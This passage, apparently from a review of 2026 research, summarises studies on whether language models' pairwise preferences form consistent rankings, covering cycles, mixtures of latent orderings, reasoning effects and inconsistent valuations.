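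Pokharel and colleagues had three small open models decide which of two homeless households, or which of two emergency patients, should come first. They point out that a ranking can be free of cycles and still be arbitrary, since a judge that follows a new random ranking in each repetition never produces a cycle. On all four data sets, Llama had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least between repetitions.

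#### Noise or several rankings

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests whether cycles arise because a model has one ranking and makes random errors. Seven open-weight models compared cities by population, isotopes by half-life, jokes by how funny they were, and people by whom a runaway car should hit. Under this explanation, a model that picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule more than noise allows, even with the prompt and item order held fixed.

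Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose it uses each of these a third of the time:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Suppose a model chooses according to one of three rankings, A > B > C, B > C > A or C > A > B, picked at random with equal probability each time. It then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A two times out of three each, so its majority preferences form a cycle although every choice follows a sensible ranking. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than one ranking did. Mixing does not fully explain the inconsistent preferences, because they also appeared in Gemma 4 31B on the three of four tasks where the method found only one ranking.

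Other recent results look more orderly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities, and a single ranking predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The two findings are compatible because many of these outcomes were far apart, such as saving one person or 1,000, and the remaining 5.6% could include cycles among close alternatives. The rankings also did not influence the models' other behaviour. When Zhou and Ackerman promised a highly ranked outcome as the prize for a good essay or translation, the result beat the version written for a low-ranked prize only 51.2% of the time.

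Reasoning before answering seems to help. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models followed rules for rational choice, including the ban on cyclic preferences, more closely when reasoning was switched on.

Choices can be free of cycles and still conflict once they involve amounts. If a model says that a customer would pay 30 dollars for one item and 20 for another, it should also say that the customer would pay 10 to exchange the second for the first. If it answers 15, the three runs contradict each other, even though the order of the two items never changes. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested such relations and concluded that no single set of values for the items can faithfully summarise the models' answers. This matters for software agents that estimate a person's values from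 such answers and then act on the estimate.
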